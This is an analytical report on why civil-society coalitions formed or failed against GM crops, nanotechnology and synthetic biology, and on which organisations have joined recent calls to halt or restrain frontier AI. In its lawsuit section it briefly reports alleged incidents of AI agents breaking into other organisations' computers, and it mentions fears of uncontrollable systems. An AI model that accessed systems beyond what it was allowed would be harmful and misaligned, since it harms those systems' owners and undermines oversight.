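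Nearly all the other signatories were environmental groups or specialist critics of technology. The list included no churches or national women's organisations. Signing also involved little commitment, since a note to the text calls the declaration a starting point and says it does not limit or bind the organisations that signed it. More than 70 eventually signed, but most may have given little more than their names. One study that Invernizzi and Foladori cite distinguishes "main" organisations, which published their own work on nanotechnology, from "secondary" ones, which signed statements and helped with events.

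Few members of the public were asking these organisations to do more. In an American survey that the declaration cites, 53 per cent of people had heard nothing about nanotechnology and 28 per cent had heard just a little. Some events might have changed this. In 2006 about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. But an opinion article in The Scientist noted that the spray might not have contained nanoparticles, and that the manufacturer apparently chose the name because "nano" sounded attractive. In 2009 doctors in China reported on seven factory workers with nanoparticles in their lungs, two of whom had died. Other researchers disputed whether the particles alone were to blame.

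The same opinion article suggested that Americans like technology and give it the benefit of the doubt. This claim rested partly on a study that followed 76 people in South Carolina for several years. That is a small sample from one state, and general goodwill towards technology would not explain why Europeans, who had been so hostile to GM food, were also fairly quiet.

*Finding Political Opportunities* (Lamprou and Hess, 2016) offers another explanation, based on interviews with 20 representatives of civil society organisations working on nanotechnology in the European Union. Six organisations did most of this work, among them the European Trade Union Confederation and the main federation of consumer bodies. Most of the organisations were not opposed to nanotechnology as such. Some received money from the EU or national governments, which made them less inclined to protest. From 2006 to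 2009 the EU also supported a project that helped such groups study the issue and form a position, but officials excluded from this process groups that demanded a moratorium.

According to a trade union interviewee, industry and the European Commission had been badly hurt before and wanted to avoid "a second GMO disaster". They included critics in discussions partly to keep them from organising protests. The mainstream bodies therefore did work on nanotechnology, but as advisers on regulation.

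That work was hard to turn into a public campaign because it involved technical disputes that matter a good deal to toxicologists but do not draw large crowds. One of the biggest was over what share of a material's particles had to be between 1 and 100 nanometres across for it to count as a nanomaterial. The Commission decided on 50 per cent in 2011, while the campaigners and the Commission's own environment department had wanted 1 per cent. A powder with 30 per cent of its particles in that range would count under the campaigners' rule but not under the Commission's.

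Critics in the United States were also divided about working with industry. The conservation group Environmental Defense developed a voluntary safety framework with the chemical company DuPont. The NewStandard reported that Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, the AFL-CIO and the United Steelworkers were among those who objected. In its open letter of 12 April, the Civil Society-Labor Coalition (2007) urged everyone to reject what it called a public relations campaign. An organisation deciding whether to join the critics could see respectable environmentalists on both sides of this dispute.

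France was a partial exception. From 2004, a small group of activists in Grenoble published pamphlets against a large nanotechnology research complex there. Unlike most critics of nanotechnology, they had a building to oppose, and the subject became much more controversial in France than elsewhere.

The European groups got some results without protests. They got an official definition, though not the one they wanted, and the EU went on to require labels for nanomaterials in cosmetics and food. Invernizzi and Foladori cite the sociologist David Hess's observation that demands for a moratorium have rarely succeeded but have helped movements negotiate over more specific demands. The threat of a campaign like the one on GM food may have achieved some of what an actual campaign would have, although the threat would have weakened with each year that passed without one.

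### Synthetic biology and a long list of signatures

Synthetic biologists design and build DNA, and sometimes whole genomes, instead of only moving genes between existing organisms. In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that it had put a laboratory-made genome into a bacterial cell, which then reproduced. *The Principles for the Oversight of Synthetic Biology*, which Friends of the Earth U.S., ICTA and the ETC Group published in March 2012, described this as a wake-up call to governments. But nobody had fallen ill, and union and church members had nothing in particular to do in response.

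The 2012 declaration went further than the nanotechnology declaration by demanding a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms. Friends of the Earth announced in *New declaration calls for precautionary oversight for the emerging field of synthetic biology* (2012) that 111 organisations supported it. The Wilson Center's *Principles for the Oversight of Synthetic Biology* gives the number as 113, and the published list of endorsers has about 116 entries. The list should have kept growing if each new supporter had made others more willing to join.

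The list of signatories was also less broad than its length suggests. Twenty of the entries are Friends of the Earth organisations in different countries or regions, and a list can grow long when one international network asks all its branches to sign. Many of the others are specialist critics of genetic engineering, such as GM Freeze and GeneWatch. Sixteen of the signatories had been among the first 44 to sign the nanotechnology principles.

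The mainstream supporters had changed too. The International Union of Food Workers signed again, but the AFL-CIO, the United Steelworkers and the International Trade Union Confederation did not. This may be partly because factory workers were already handling nanoparticles in 2007, while synthetic organisms were mostly still in laboratories in 2012. The organisations did not record why they were absent, and nobody may have pressed them to sign.

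Religious bodies were better represented than in 2007, and included the Jamaican Council of Churches, the United Methodist Church's board for social questions and a working group of the Canadian Council of Churches. Altering life is a more natural subject for a church than the safety of factory dust. But the declaration repeated the non-binding note from its predecessor almost word for word.

The declaration's content may also have put some groups off. It would have banned the use of synthetic biology to change human genes or the microbes that live in people, however useful the result. It also presented using engineered microbes to make artemisinin, a malaria drug, as a threat to the farmers who grew the plant that the drug came from. A development charity might sympathise with those farmers and still hesitate to discourage a cheaper supply of the drug.

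### Genome editing and the old members of the British freeze

Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species. In Britain, it gave campaigners a chance to revive an existing coalition instead of building a new one. Sustain, an alliance of food and farming organisations, had supported the Five Year Freeze after consulting its members.

In May and June 2020 the campaign group A Bigger Conversation surveyed Sustain's 105 members and 28 other organisations to find out what remained of that agreement. GMWatch's *Survey* (2020), which republishes the results, reports that 37 replied and that nearly half of them had no official position on genome editing. Among the rest, a moratorium was more popular than a ban. Twenty-one organisations said they knew about different methods of genome editing, but none named a method or mentioned any research.

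The share of the 133 organisations with a position could be anywhere from 14 per cent, if only 19 of the 37 that replied had one, to 86 per cent, if all those that didn't reply had one too. The lower end seems more likely, because organisations with a policy on a subject are usually keener to answer questions about it. A Bigger Conversation wanted a new "coalition of caution", so it had a reason to stress how little was happening, but anyone could have checked its remark that few groups mentioned genome editing on their websites or in their policy briefings.

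A large majority of respondents thought genome editing was relevant to their work now or would be in future. The survey suggests that groups stayed silent anyway because many were busy with what Brexit would do to farm payments and food standards, and few understood the technology well enough to explain it. GMWatch said the subject was hard to break down into "campaign-friendly soundbites". Respondents fell back on familiar worries about corporate control and left the details to specialists.

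Campaigners against gene editing also had nothing like the 1996 shipments of genetically modified soya, and supermarkets would have been harder to pressure. In 1999 a shop could test its ingredients for foreign genes and promise customers there were none. Tests cannot always detect gene editing, so a shop promising no edited ingredients would have to trust every supplier.

The survey predates the main political debate. Parliament relaxed the rules for England in the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, and some organisations may have formed a position during that debate. The evidence supports the claim that the old coalition was unprepared in 2020, but it does not establish what its members did afterwards.

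### New Zealand after the moratorium

New Zealand's campaign attracted people easily. *Making Resistance Politics* (Tucker, 2011) describes the protests between 2000 and 2003 as some of the country's largest since those against the 1981 South African rugby tour. The royal commission on genetic modification that the government set up in 2000 received nearly 11,000 submissions, 92 per cent of them opposed. As with the British "GM Nation?" debate, people who felt strongly were the most likely to write in.

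The commission nevertheless recommended proceeding with care. The government introduced a moratorium on commercial releases in 2001 and let it expire in October 2003. Campaigners had tried to make it permanent, and O'Brien found that active protest collapsed when they failed.

The expiry date had given everyone a deadline to work towards, and after it passed there was very little left to oppose. British activists could still pull up crops in trial fields, and O'Brien counted 50 cases of this between 1996 and 2016. He found no recorded case in New Zealand, which had few field trials, though activists there damaged laboratory trials three times.

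One activist still told Tucker that the movement had been "stunningly successful". By 2011 no company had applied to grow a GM crop commercially, and the only commercial application of any kind was for a horse vaccine. The activist also said that most food companies had turned away from GM ingredients. Tucker's 18 interviewees were all leading activists with reason to think well of their own work, but the lack of applications does not depend on their opinion. Companies may have stayed away because they feared protests, or because New Zealand is a small market that few seed firms would adapt a crop for.

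Protest also fell in Britain after 2003, when the government moved away from large-scale planting. A drop in protest can therefore follow either a defeat or a victory, and the number of demonstrations alone is not enough to tell which. O'Brien considers both campaigns successful because neither country later grew GM crops commercially on a large scale.

### What six cases can support

| Case | Problem defined for outsiders | Trigger event | Fit with existing organisations | Target that could be pressed | Result |
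|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food, Britain | Yes | BSE, unlabelled soya | Broad | Supermarkets, councils, ministers | Large coalition, market closed |
| GM food, United States | Yes | Monarch butterflies, StarLink | Some farm, consumer and church groups | Weak, with sales spread over many companies | Little effect |
| Nanotechnology | Partly, as many different materials | Weak or disputed | Good for unions, poor for most others | Regulators, who invited critics in | Signatures and expert lobbying |
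| Synthetic biology | Mainly for specialists | None that affected the public | A few churches, one union federation | Weak, with few products on sale | Signatures |
| Genome editing, Britain, to 2020 | No, too technical | None | Good, by the groups' own account | Weak, because editing is hard to detect | Little activity |
| GM food, New Zealand | Yes | Unlabelled soya | Not well documented | Government, until October 2003 | Mass protest, then collapse |

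On this reading, the American campaign failed mainly because it lacked a target, and New Zealand's campaign lost its target. The nanotechnology and synthetic biology campaigns lacked a convincing trigger, and the British groups had no simple account of genome editing. But anyone filling in such a table already knows how each campaign ended, and may call a target weak because the campaign against it failed. Four conditions that can each be present or absent also give 16 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them.

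The cases are also not independent. The ETC Group, under one name or another, worked on GM crops, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. European officials treated critics of nanotechnology as they did because of what had happened over GM food, so the success of one campaign helped to prevent another. All six cases were also visible enough to leave behind declarations, surveys or academic studies. If a few scientists in the 1980s worried about a technology but never managed to explain their concern in terms others understood, their failure probably went unrecorded, so the table is bound to understate how often campaigns fail at the start.

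A few cases can still disprove a general rule. The nanotechnology case shows that support from large unions isn't enough to produce a mass campaign, and the American case shows that capable early critics and a well-publicised scare aren't enough either, even together. Neither case can show how often such campaigns fail or which condition matters most. Suppose a target within reach raises a campaign's chance of recruiting widely from 20 to 40 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 80 campaigns with such a target and 80 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

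## Which mainstream groups have joined calls to restrain frontier AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. One of them was Elon Musk, who soon founded his own AI company. The signatories acted as individuals, so no union or church had to ask its members whether to support the letter.

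FLI used the same method for its next major statement but attracted a wider range of signatories. On 22 October 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at almost every mental task. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories at the launch. They included President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative activist Steve Bannon, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry (Combs, *'Protect what's human'*, 2026). That range could reassure a union leader who feared that the cause belonged to one political party, but individual signatories such as Prince Harry have no branches through which to circulate a briefing.

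Other campaigners had begun recruiting organisations a month earlier. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", or limits that no AI developer may cross. Fast Company (2025) reported more than 200 signatories and 70 partner organisations. Two AI policy groups, the French Centre for AI Safety and The Future Society, coordinated the campaign with a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The individual signatories included a co-founder of OpenAI and Anthropic's head of information security, but their signatures did not bind their companies.

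Employees of AI companies have continued to sign statements as individuals. On 6 October 2026, Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) reported that 1,386 of them had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement from July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing frontier AI. Someone can sign that without wanting a slowdown yet.

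### A declaration that organisations helped to write

In early January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in New Orleans. Many would not normally have shared a platform, and they did not know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, a summary of a report in The Verge. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) helped organise the meeting and deliberately excluded the technology companies, whose executives had attended its 2017 conference on AI.

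The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration of 4 March 2026. Hardin (2026) explained in FLI's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, that the participants wrote it over several workshops and finalised it after the New Orleans meeting. Recruiting blocs this way is more demanding than circulating a finished text, but a union official who has spent two days arguing over a sentence has a reason to defend it afterwards and can tell colleagues what the other side conceded.

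The declaration contains 33 principles by FLI's count, and only one would prohibit superintelligence. Others would deny AI systems legal personhood, require companies to label bots, and make executives criminally liable for some serious harms. A parents' organisation could join because of the passages on children, and an actors' union because of those on human creativity. Signing meant endorsing the whole declaration, so the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen and broadcast performers, are now on record as supporting the prohibition. Their signatures are better evidence that the unions support the prohibition than that either is worried about superintelligence.

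The AFL-CIO Tech Institute also signed the declaration, but the AFL-CIO itself was not on the list of signatories as of May 2026. The federation does sign some statements on AI. It and the Tech Institute signed separately a letter to Congress about protecting workers, published by the Economic Policy Institute. Other signatories of that letter include FLI, the AFT, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees.

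Attack of the Fanboy listed the Writers Guild as a supporter of the declaration, but the guild is not on the declaration's own list. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals endorsed the text as an individual, which does not commit the association or its member churches. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, also signed as an individual, but the union signed too.

### Sorting the 42 organisations on display

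The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of 42 organisations above a much longer written list. The table sorts those 42 by purpose. "AI groups" work mainly on AI, whether they campaign, do research or advise governments. "Mass-membership bodies" are organisations that ordinary people join or support with regular payments.

| Type | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
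| AI groups | 11 | AI Ethics and Governance Institute, Alliance for Secure AI, Center for AI and Digital Policy, CivAI, ControlAI, Evitable, Fathom, Future of Life Institute, Organized Intelligence, Pause AI, Seismic Foundation |
| Mass-membership bodies | 6 | American Federation of Teachers, Common Cause, Common Cause California, Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen, SAG-AFTRA |
| Faith bodies | 3 | Blessed Mother Family Foundation, Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association |
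| Others | 22 | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, The B Team, Center for Countering Digital Hate, Center for Humane Technology, Center for Responsible Technology, Center for Study of Responsive Law, Civilization Research Institute, David's Legacy Foundation, Design It For Us, Economic Security Project, Ekō, Ethical Tech Project, Heat Initiative, Human Change Foundation, Institute for Family Studies, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Parents RISE!, Project Liberty Institute, Protect Democracy, Servitium AI and Serviti Corp, Tech Oversight Project, UltraViolet |

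Some of these classifications are debatable. Common Cause California is a state branch of Common Cause, so the six mass-membership groups are only five separate organizations. Ekō and UltraViolet are online campaign groups whose supporters mostly sign petitions. Counting those supporters as members would raise the total from six to eight. Progressive Democrats of America has members, but it exists to influence a political party, so its support for a political campaign is less surprising than a teachers' union's.

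At least ten of the 22 "others" also work on digital technology or its harms, such as the Center for Humane Technology and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's safety online. Together with the 11 AI groups, they make up at least half of the 42 logos. Only two of the 42 groups are trade unions, and none of the three faith bodies is a denomination with its own congregations. Not all the endorsements are independent, since the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader founded both Public Citizen and the Center for Study of Responsive Law and also endorsed the declaration personally.

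The written list is much longer, with 296 organisations on 12 May 2026 after removing 14 repeats. If it had the same share of mass-membership bodies as the logos (6 of 42), it would include about 42 of them. That estimate is probably too high, because campaigns normally display their best-known supporters first.

The list does not show how each organisation decided to sign or what else it contributed. Those that sent someone to New Orleans gave at least a few days of a senior person's time, while the others may only have filled in a form.

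Ekō is an exception because it is mobilising its own supporters. On its *Pro Human Declaration* page, it aims to get one million people to back the text before campaigners deliver it to policymakers and company executives. But the statement people sign on another Ekō page, *Say No To Reckless AI*, is easier to support than the declaration itself. It endorses "a future in which artificial intelligence serves humanity" and does not mention the prohibition on superintelligence, which is listed with the other principles above the form. If Ekō reaches a million, it will have good evidence that many people want governments to protect human work and dignity, but much less evidence about how many want to stop superintelligence.

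### The Pope and the churches

Pope Leo XIV warned of the risks that AI poses to humanity without joining a coalition. He did so in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter setting out Catholic teaching, published in May 2026. A parish priest can preach on it whether or not his bishop has endorsed a declaration written in New Orleans, so it can reach people whom no campaign has contacted.

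The Pope's encyclical also gives campaigners something to cite. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists an article about it as further reading, next to one about New York nurses who lost work to AI. But the Pope's teaching does not make a diocese a member of a campaign or give anyone the job of working on the issue. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops likewise supported the substance of the nuclear freeze but insisted on their own wording.

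The campaigns have personal links to the Vatican. Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. Combs reported that Garcia later settled the case, endorsed an FLI advertising campaign and had an audience with the Pope. The meeting suggests that a bereaved mother can get a hearing where a specialist in AI risk might not, although the harm she describes is concentrated and has a known victim. The meeting is not evidence that the Vatican supports FLI's demands.

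In June 2026, the World Council of Churches, whose members are mostly Protestant and Orthodox, signed a joint statement on AI in warfare, along with more than 200 other signatories. The digital rights organisation Access Now published the statement. This was a more conventional step, since churches have worked on war and weapons for generations. The council's signature counts as support for restraint in the military use of AI, but not for a general halt to frontier AI.

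### Human rights groups ask for a moratorium

Three months later, on 29 September, civil society organisations demanded a moratorium on frontier AI itself. Many of them came from digital rights, labour rights, racial justice and similar fields. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian organisation that defends press freedom, reproduces the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). IFEX is an international network of such groups.

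The signatories connected the new demand to their existing work. They acknowledged experts' warnings of an existential threat in one sentence, then turned to mass fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs. They also linked to the June statement as an earlier warning about the reckless pace of AI development, but the link does not show that the June signatories support the new demand. An organisation that supported the first statement might well have refused the second, since stopping the sale of a chatbot is a much larger request than restricting AI on the battlefield.

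The September statement had a smaller response. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* counts organisations and individual experts together, so the number of organisations is lower. Even if all sixty or so were organisations, that would be less than a third of the June total of more than 200, which may itself include individuals. But the groups had little time to gather names. The statement refers to AI developers' recent acceptance that they needed to slow down, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown only on 12 September. An organisation that needs a vote of its members could not have joined in 17 days.

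Most of the signatories therefore probably decided through their staff or boards, and most are known only to have signed. Media Rights Agenda did slightly more by publishing the full text for its readers on 9 October. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which monitors companies' conduct, also published an opinion article titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*.

The demand for a moratorium went further than most human rights work on AI. On 14 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to governments and AI companies about "unprecedented risks". The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* quotes him asking them to govern frontier models through international bodies and on the basis of human rights law. The newspaper's *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that a week later the EU, Singapore and 19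 other countries called for international oversight but did not explicitly ask for a slowdown.

Larger charities have tended to make narrower requests. In July 2026 the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, coordinated a statement in which more than 50 organisations and experts, including Amnesty International and Save the Children, asked governments for ten measures to make AI safe for children. Save the Children can explain this request to its donors in a sentence, and it can keep asking for safer chatbots whether or not anyone builds an uncontrollable AI system.

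### Four nonprofits go to court

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company in the San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. Common Dreams lists the plaintiffs as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them.

Of the four, Public Citizen is the clearest example of a mainstream group, having campaigned on consumer protection and government since the 1970s. The Heat Initiative already worked on the harm that technology companies do to children, and the Alliance for Secure AI is an AI group. The founder of the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Phil Aroneanu, previously helped start the climate campaign 350.org. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI all appear among the 42 logos, so the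 lawsuit brought few new organisations into the campaign. However, it required far more from those that took part than the declaration had.

The coalition's members gave their reasons in a joint announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. Two of the speakers clearly used frame bridging, which links a cause to concerns people already have. Aroneanu spoke about work, schools and energy bills before he discussed the freeze. Brooke Istook, who runs the Heat Initiative, began with chatbots that had pushed children towards suicide, then argued that the protections her group had spent years fighting for would not be enough if companies lost control of their systems.

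The plaintiffs say the companies have broken California's Unfair Competition Law in several ways. That law already forbids unlawful and unfair business practices, so the case does not need a new law on AI. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) describes three public policies that the complaint relies on: the safe development of frontier AI, the duty of businesses not to create a public nuisance, and the protection of computer systems from unauthorised access. As evidence, the plaintiffs cite incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and the companies' own statements that their technology could be catastrophic.

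The plaintiffs can quote warnings from the AI companies' own chief executives, which is unusually convenient. Campaigners against GM crops had to persuade people that the seed companies were wrong about the risk. The AI companies may answer that a warning about what AI could do in future is not an admission that today's products are unlawful. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies had not replied when Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* was published.

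The plaintiffs also have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. This is difficult to show for a diffuse risk, since nobody can yet point to a loss from a disaster that has not happened. The four organisations say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the acute harms that the companies' models threaten, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. Joining a campaign usually takes staff time away from other causes, and these groups have made that diversion part of their legal case.

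The lawsuit is a deeper commitment than almost anything else mainstream groups have done about frontier AI. It takes staff and money, puts each organisation's reputation at some risk, and could last for years. But it does not mobilise anyone, and because the case can proceed without Public Citizen's supporters attending a meeting or writing a letter, it is not a measure of how strongly they feel.

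### YouTube creators and people in the street

On 3 October 2026 a group of online video creators launched Team Human. They asked viewers to sign a statement saying that AI is moving faster than people can control it and calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Participants included the engineer Mark Rober and the animated science channel Kurzgesagt. In *#TeamHuman*, the campaign advertises that its creators have more than 300 million subscribers in total.

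Diario TI pointed out that the 300 million on the website is the sum of the channels' subscriptions, not a count of people or signatures. If the average viewer subscribes to three of the channels, the creators reach 100 million people. If one in a thousand of those people signs, Team Human would have 100,000 signatures. That is more than three times the total for the 2023 pause letter, but only 1/3,000 of 300 million.

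The creators are individuals and businesses rather than membership organisations, so Team Human is not evidence that mainstream civil society has joined. It may help later, since someone who watches Rober for his squirrel mazes and hears him talk about AI might propose a motion to her union branch. Creators have also organised over a more concentrated harm. About 800 writers, artists and musicians signed "Stealing Isn't Innovation", which IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* describes as a campaign against companies that train AI on copyrighted work without permission or payment. The signatories know whose work the companies took, and they want consent and payment rather than a halt to frontier AI.

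Street protests require more commitment and have attracted far fewer people. PauseAI, an activist group founded in 2023 to seek an international halt, gathered several dozen people outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 for a mock trial over the company's safety promises. That September, an activist went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. These people came as members of AI protest groups or on their own, so neither protest is evidence that a union or a church was prepared to mobilize its members.

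Pull the Plug, another grassroots campaign, has spread mainly through social media. IBTimes UK reported that one video associated with it had more than 300,000 views and that a compilation about AI-generated sexual images had 2.2 million likes, though a like takes even less effort than a signature. ControlAI has focused on Parliament, and says that more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties support its call for stronger safeguards. Unlike most signatories, parliamentarians can change the law, but they also joined as individuals.

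### Who organised and paid

FLI organised the 2023 letter and the superintelligence statement, and brought together the coalition behind the declaration. It has more than 35 full-time staff. Much of its wealth came from a single cryptocurrency gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum network. It is also paying for "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign that began in February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin put the campaign's budget at up to $8 million.

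That is about six times what the national office of the American nuclear freeze campaign spent in a year at its peak, or roughly twice as much after inflation. But the freeze office had the support of a large network of local chapters. FLI also asks for something milder in its advertisements than in its statements. Combs describes one advertisement in which a narrator says that machines cannot raise children, and another that ends with a request to "regulate AI". Viewers in Iowa could agree with both without learning that FLI wants to prohibit superintelligence.

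The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, supports the Team Human campaign and has promised to deliver its signatures to politicians in Washington and Brussels. Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz founded the campaign. Team Human says that nobody paid creators to sign, but it acknowledges that the Center separately sponsors some videos about AI safety, which creators have to label as sponsored. A viewer who sees a sponsored video and a signature from the same creator may reasonably wonder how separate the two are.

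The Center has also spent money on other parts of the entertainment business. Its October 2026 press release, *Center for AI Safety Launches Three Creator Initiatives to Mobilize Public Voices*, describes a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes and an invitation-only retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators and media executives.

The largest known sums therefore come from AI groups, not from the organisations they have recruited. This is normal early in a campaign, because the people who care most have to pay for the first meetings. It also lets critics say that one wealthy institute has assembled its own supporters. Dawn noted that leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House already accuse FLI of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. The lawsuit is some evidence that the recruited groups' support is their own, because Public Citizen has put its name and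 staff time into it, although it is unclear whether outside donors are helping with the costs.

### What would end a halt

Most of these campaigns frame their demands as precautions, but they differ widely on what should stop and what would allow it to restart.

| Demand | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model | After at least six months |
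| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Development of superintelligence | Once there is "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" |
| Joint statement, 29 September 2026 | Development, deployment, financing and sale of frontier AI | Once five conditions are in place, including independent certification and company liability |
| Team Human, October 2026 | Nothing outright; development would slow worldwide | No condition in the statement |
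| Lawsuit, November 2026 | Development and deployment of any system more capable than each company's current best | Once the technology is "under control" and Americans have "a say and a stake in its future", in Aroneanu's words |

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 set almost the same two conditions as the declaration. The 2023 letter also said laboratories should build powerful systems only once they were confident the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. But its six-month minimum was the only part anyone could check by date.

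Neither FLI text defines how much agreement counts as a scientific consensus. If a survey found that 85 per cent of AI researchers thought superintelligence could be built safely, a company would call that a consensus, while a campaigner would object that one expert in seven expected it to go wrong. The prohibition would also last until both scientists and the public agreed, and one group might agree before the other. A union that signed the declaration has in effect supported a halt of unknown length, as the members of the Five Year Freeze discovered they had done in 2004.

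The September statement is easier to check because most of its conditions are things that governments can pass into law:

- independent assessment and certification of advanced models before release, including ways to contain them and shut them down
- publication of spending on safety, serious incidents and failed tests
- continuing checks on human rights and the environment, with civil and criminal liability for companies and executives
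- a prohibition on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as some forms of self-improvement
- strict controls on the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

The fourth condition would still apply after the moratorium ended. A government that met all five could allow frontier development to resume, but it would still have to forbid a system that might improve itself faster than people could contain it. An organisation could therefore support the statement either as a temporary halt or as a permanent ban on the most dangerous systems.

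The statement would also stop more now than any of the other four. Its signatories want companies to stop deploying and selling frontier models, which they define as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. If that includes the best models already on sale, millions of people would lose a product they use at work, including some members of unions and rights groups. The lawsuit would freeze only the next models, so these people could keep using the current ones.

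Another advantage of a court order is that a named judge would decide whether the companies had done enough. But it is hard to measure whether a new model is "more capable". If it is better than its predecessor at writing software but worse at chemistry, the company and the plaintiffs could each produce a test that supports their view. Aroneanu has said that any halt must specify which work has to stop, how to verify that it has stopped and what happens to a company that violates the halt, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*. He thinks this requires government inspectors, and a judge in San Francisco does not have any.

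The order would also bind only the five defendants. The Irreplaceable Education Fund argues that a halt need not weaken the United States against China if Washington negotiates an agreement with Beijing, and it has asked the new Congress to start with a freeze. The nuclear freeze campaign called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop together, but the organisations now seeking an order from a Californian court have to make the case for an agreement with China separately.

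## How far the earlier patterns apply to frontier AI

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had taken part in several protests over AI, asked whether such protests could lead to a US pause in AI development within about five years. Harrison took as a precedent the European campaign against GM crops, whose activists had also faced rich companies and had won without a disaster that anyone could blame on the technology. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and surveyed six historians. Harrison was less confident about the lessons for AI, which drew on another ten hours of reading about social movements.

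The comparison was encouraging for AI protesters in some ways. Polls showed that the public was worried, small protests were getting a lot of press coverage, and biotechnology firms had probably spent more on lobbying in the 1990s than AI companies were spending in 2023. But Harrison thought a lack of political allies outweighed all this. Green and Christian Democrat politicians who sympathised with the GM protesters had held office in Europe, whereas no party in power wanted to pause AI.

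### Political allies since 2023

AI campaigners now have more sympathisers in government, but hardly any who want a pause. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders backed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", an appeal started by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister. Hindustan Times (2026) lists the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa among the backers, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The leaders wanted companies to test their models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also asked UN members to consider a new institution that would convene governments when AI systems reached certain capability levels, which would be negotiated later.

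The American government has the most power over the leading developers, and President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Yet Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that administration officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. The White House can evidently stop a model, so campaigners have to persuade it that loss of control is a good enough reason to do so.

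*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Democrats won control of Congress in November and that political groups favouring rapid AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. One such network, Leading the Future, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in 2025. By Harrison's count, American biotechnology companies spent just over $140 million on lobbying in the five years from 1998. Election spending and lobbying are different, but AI companies no longer look like the weaker lobby, as Harrison had warned might happen.

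Many of the winners had campaigned against data centres, the buildings full of computers where AI companies train and run their models. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, promised a moratorium on building them. Such politicians may well vote for stricter rules on AI, but opposing data centres does not commit them to supporting an international halt. On the point Harrison thought most important, campaigners have gained allies for regulation but very few for a pause.

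### Critics who knew the developers

A small critical community defined the danger of GM crops long before most people had heard of them, and frontier AI had such a community too. *Whose Safety* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) draws on earlier research to describe AI safety researchers as a close-knit group with shared funders, methods and vocabulary that developed mainly outside universities.

The GM critics had come from campaigns on hunger, farming and nuclear power, and their early circle included a union leader and a chaplain. They already knew people in the kinds of organisation they later wanted to recruit. AI critics were more likely to know people at AI companies. If personal ties matter as much as research on coalitions suggests, AI campaigners should find it much easier to recruit engineers than churches.

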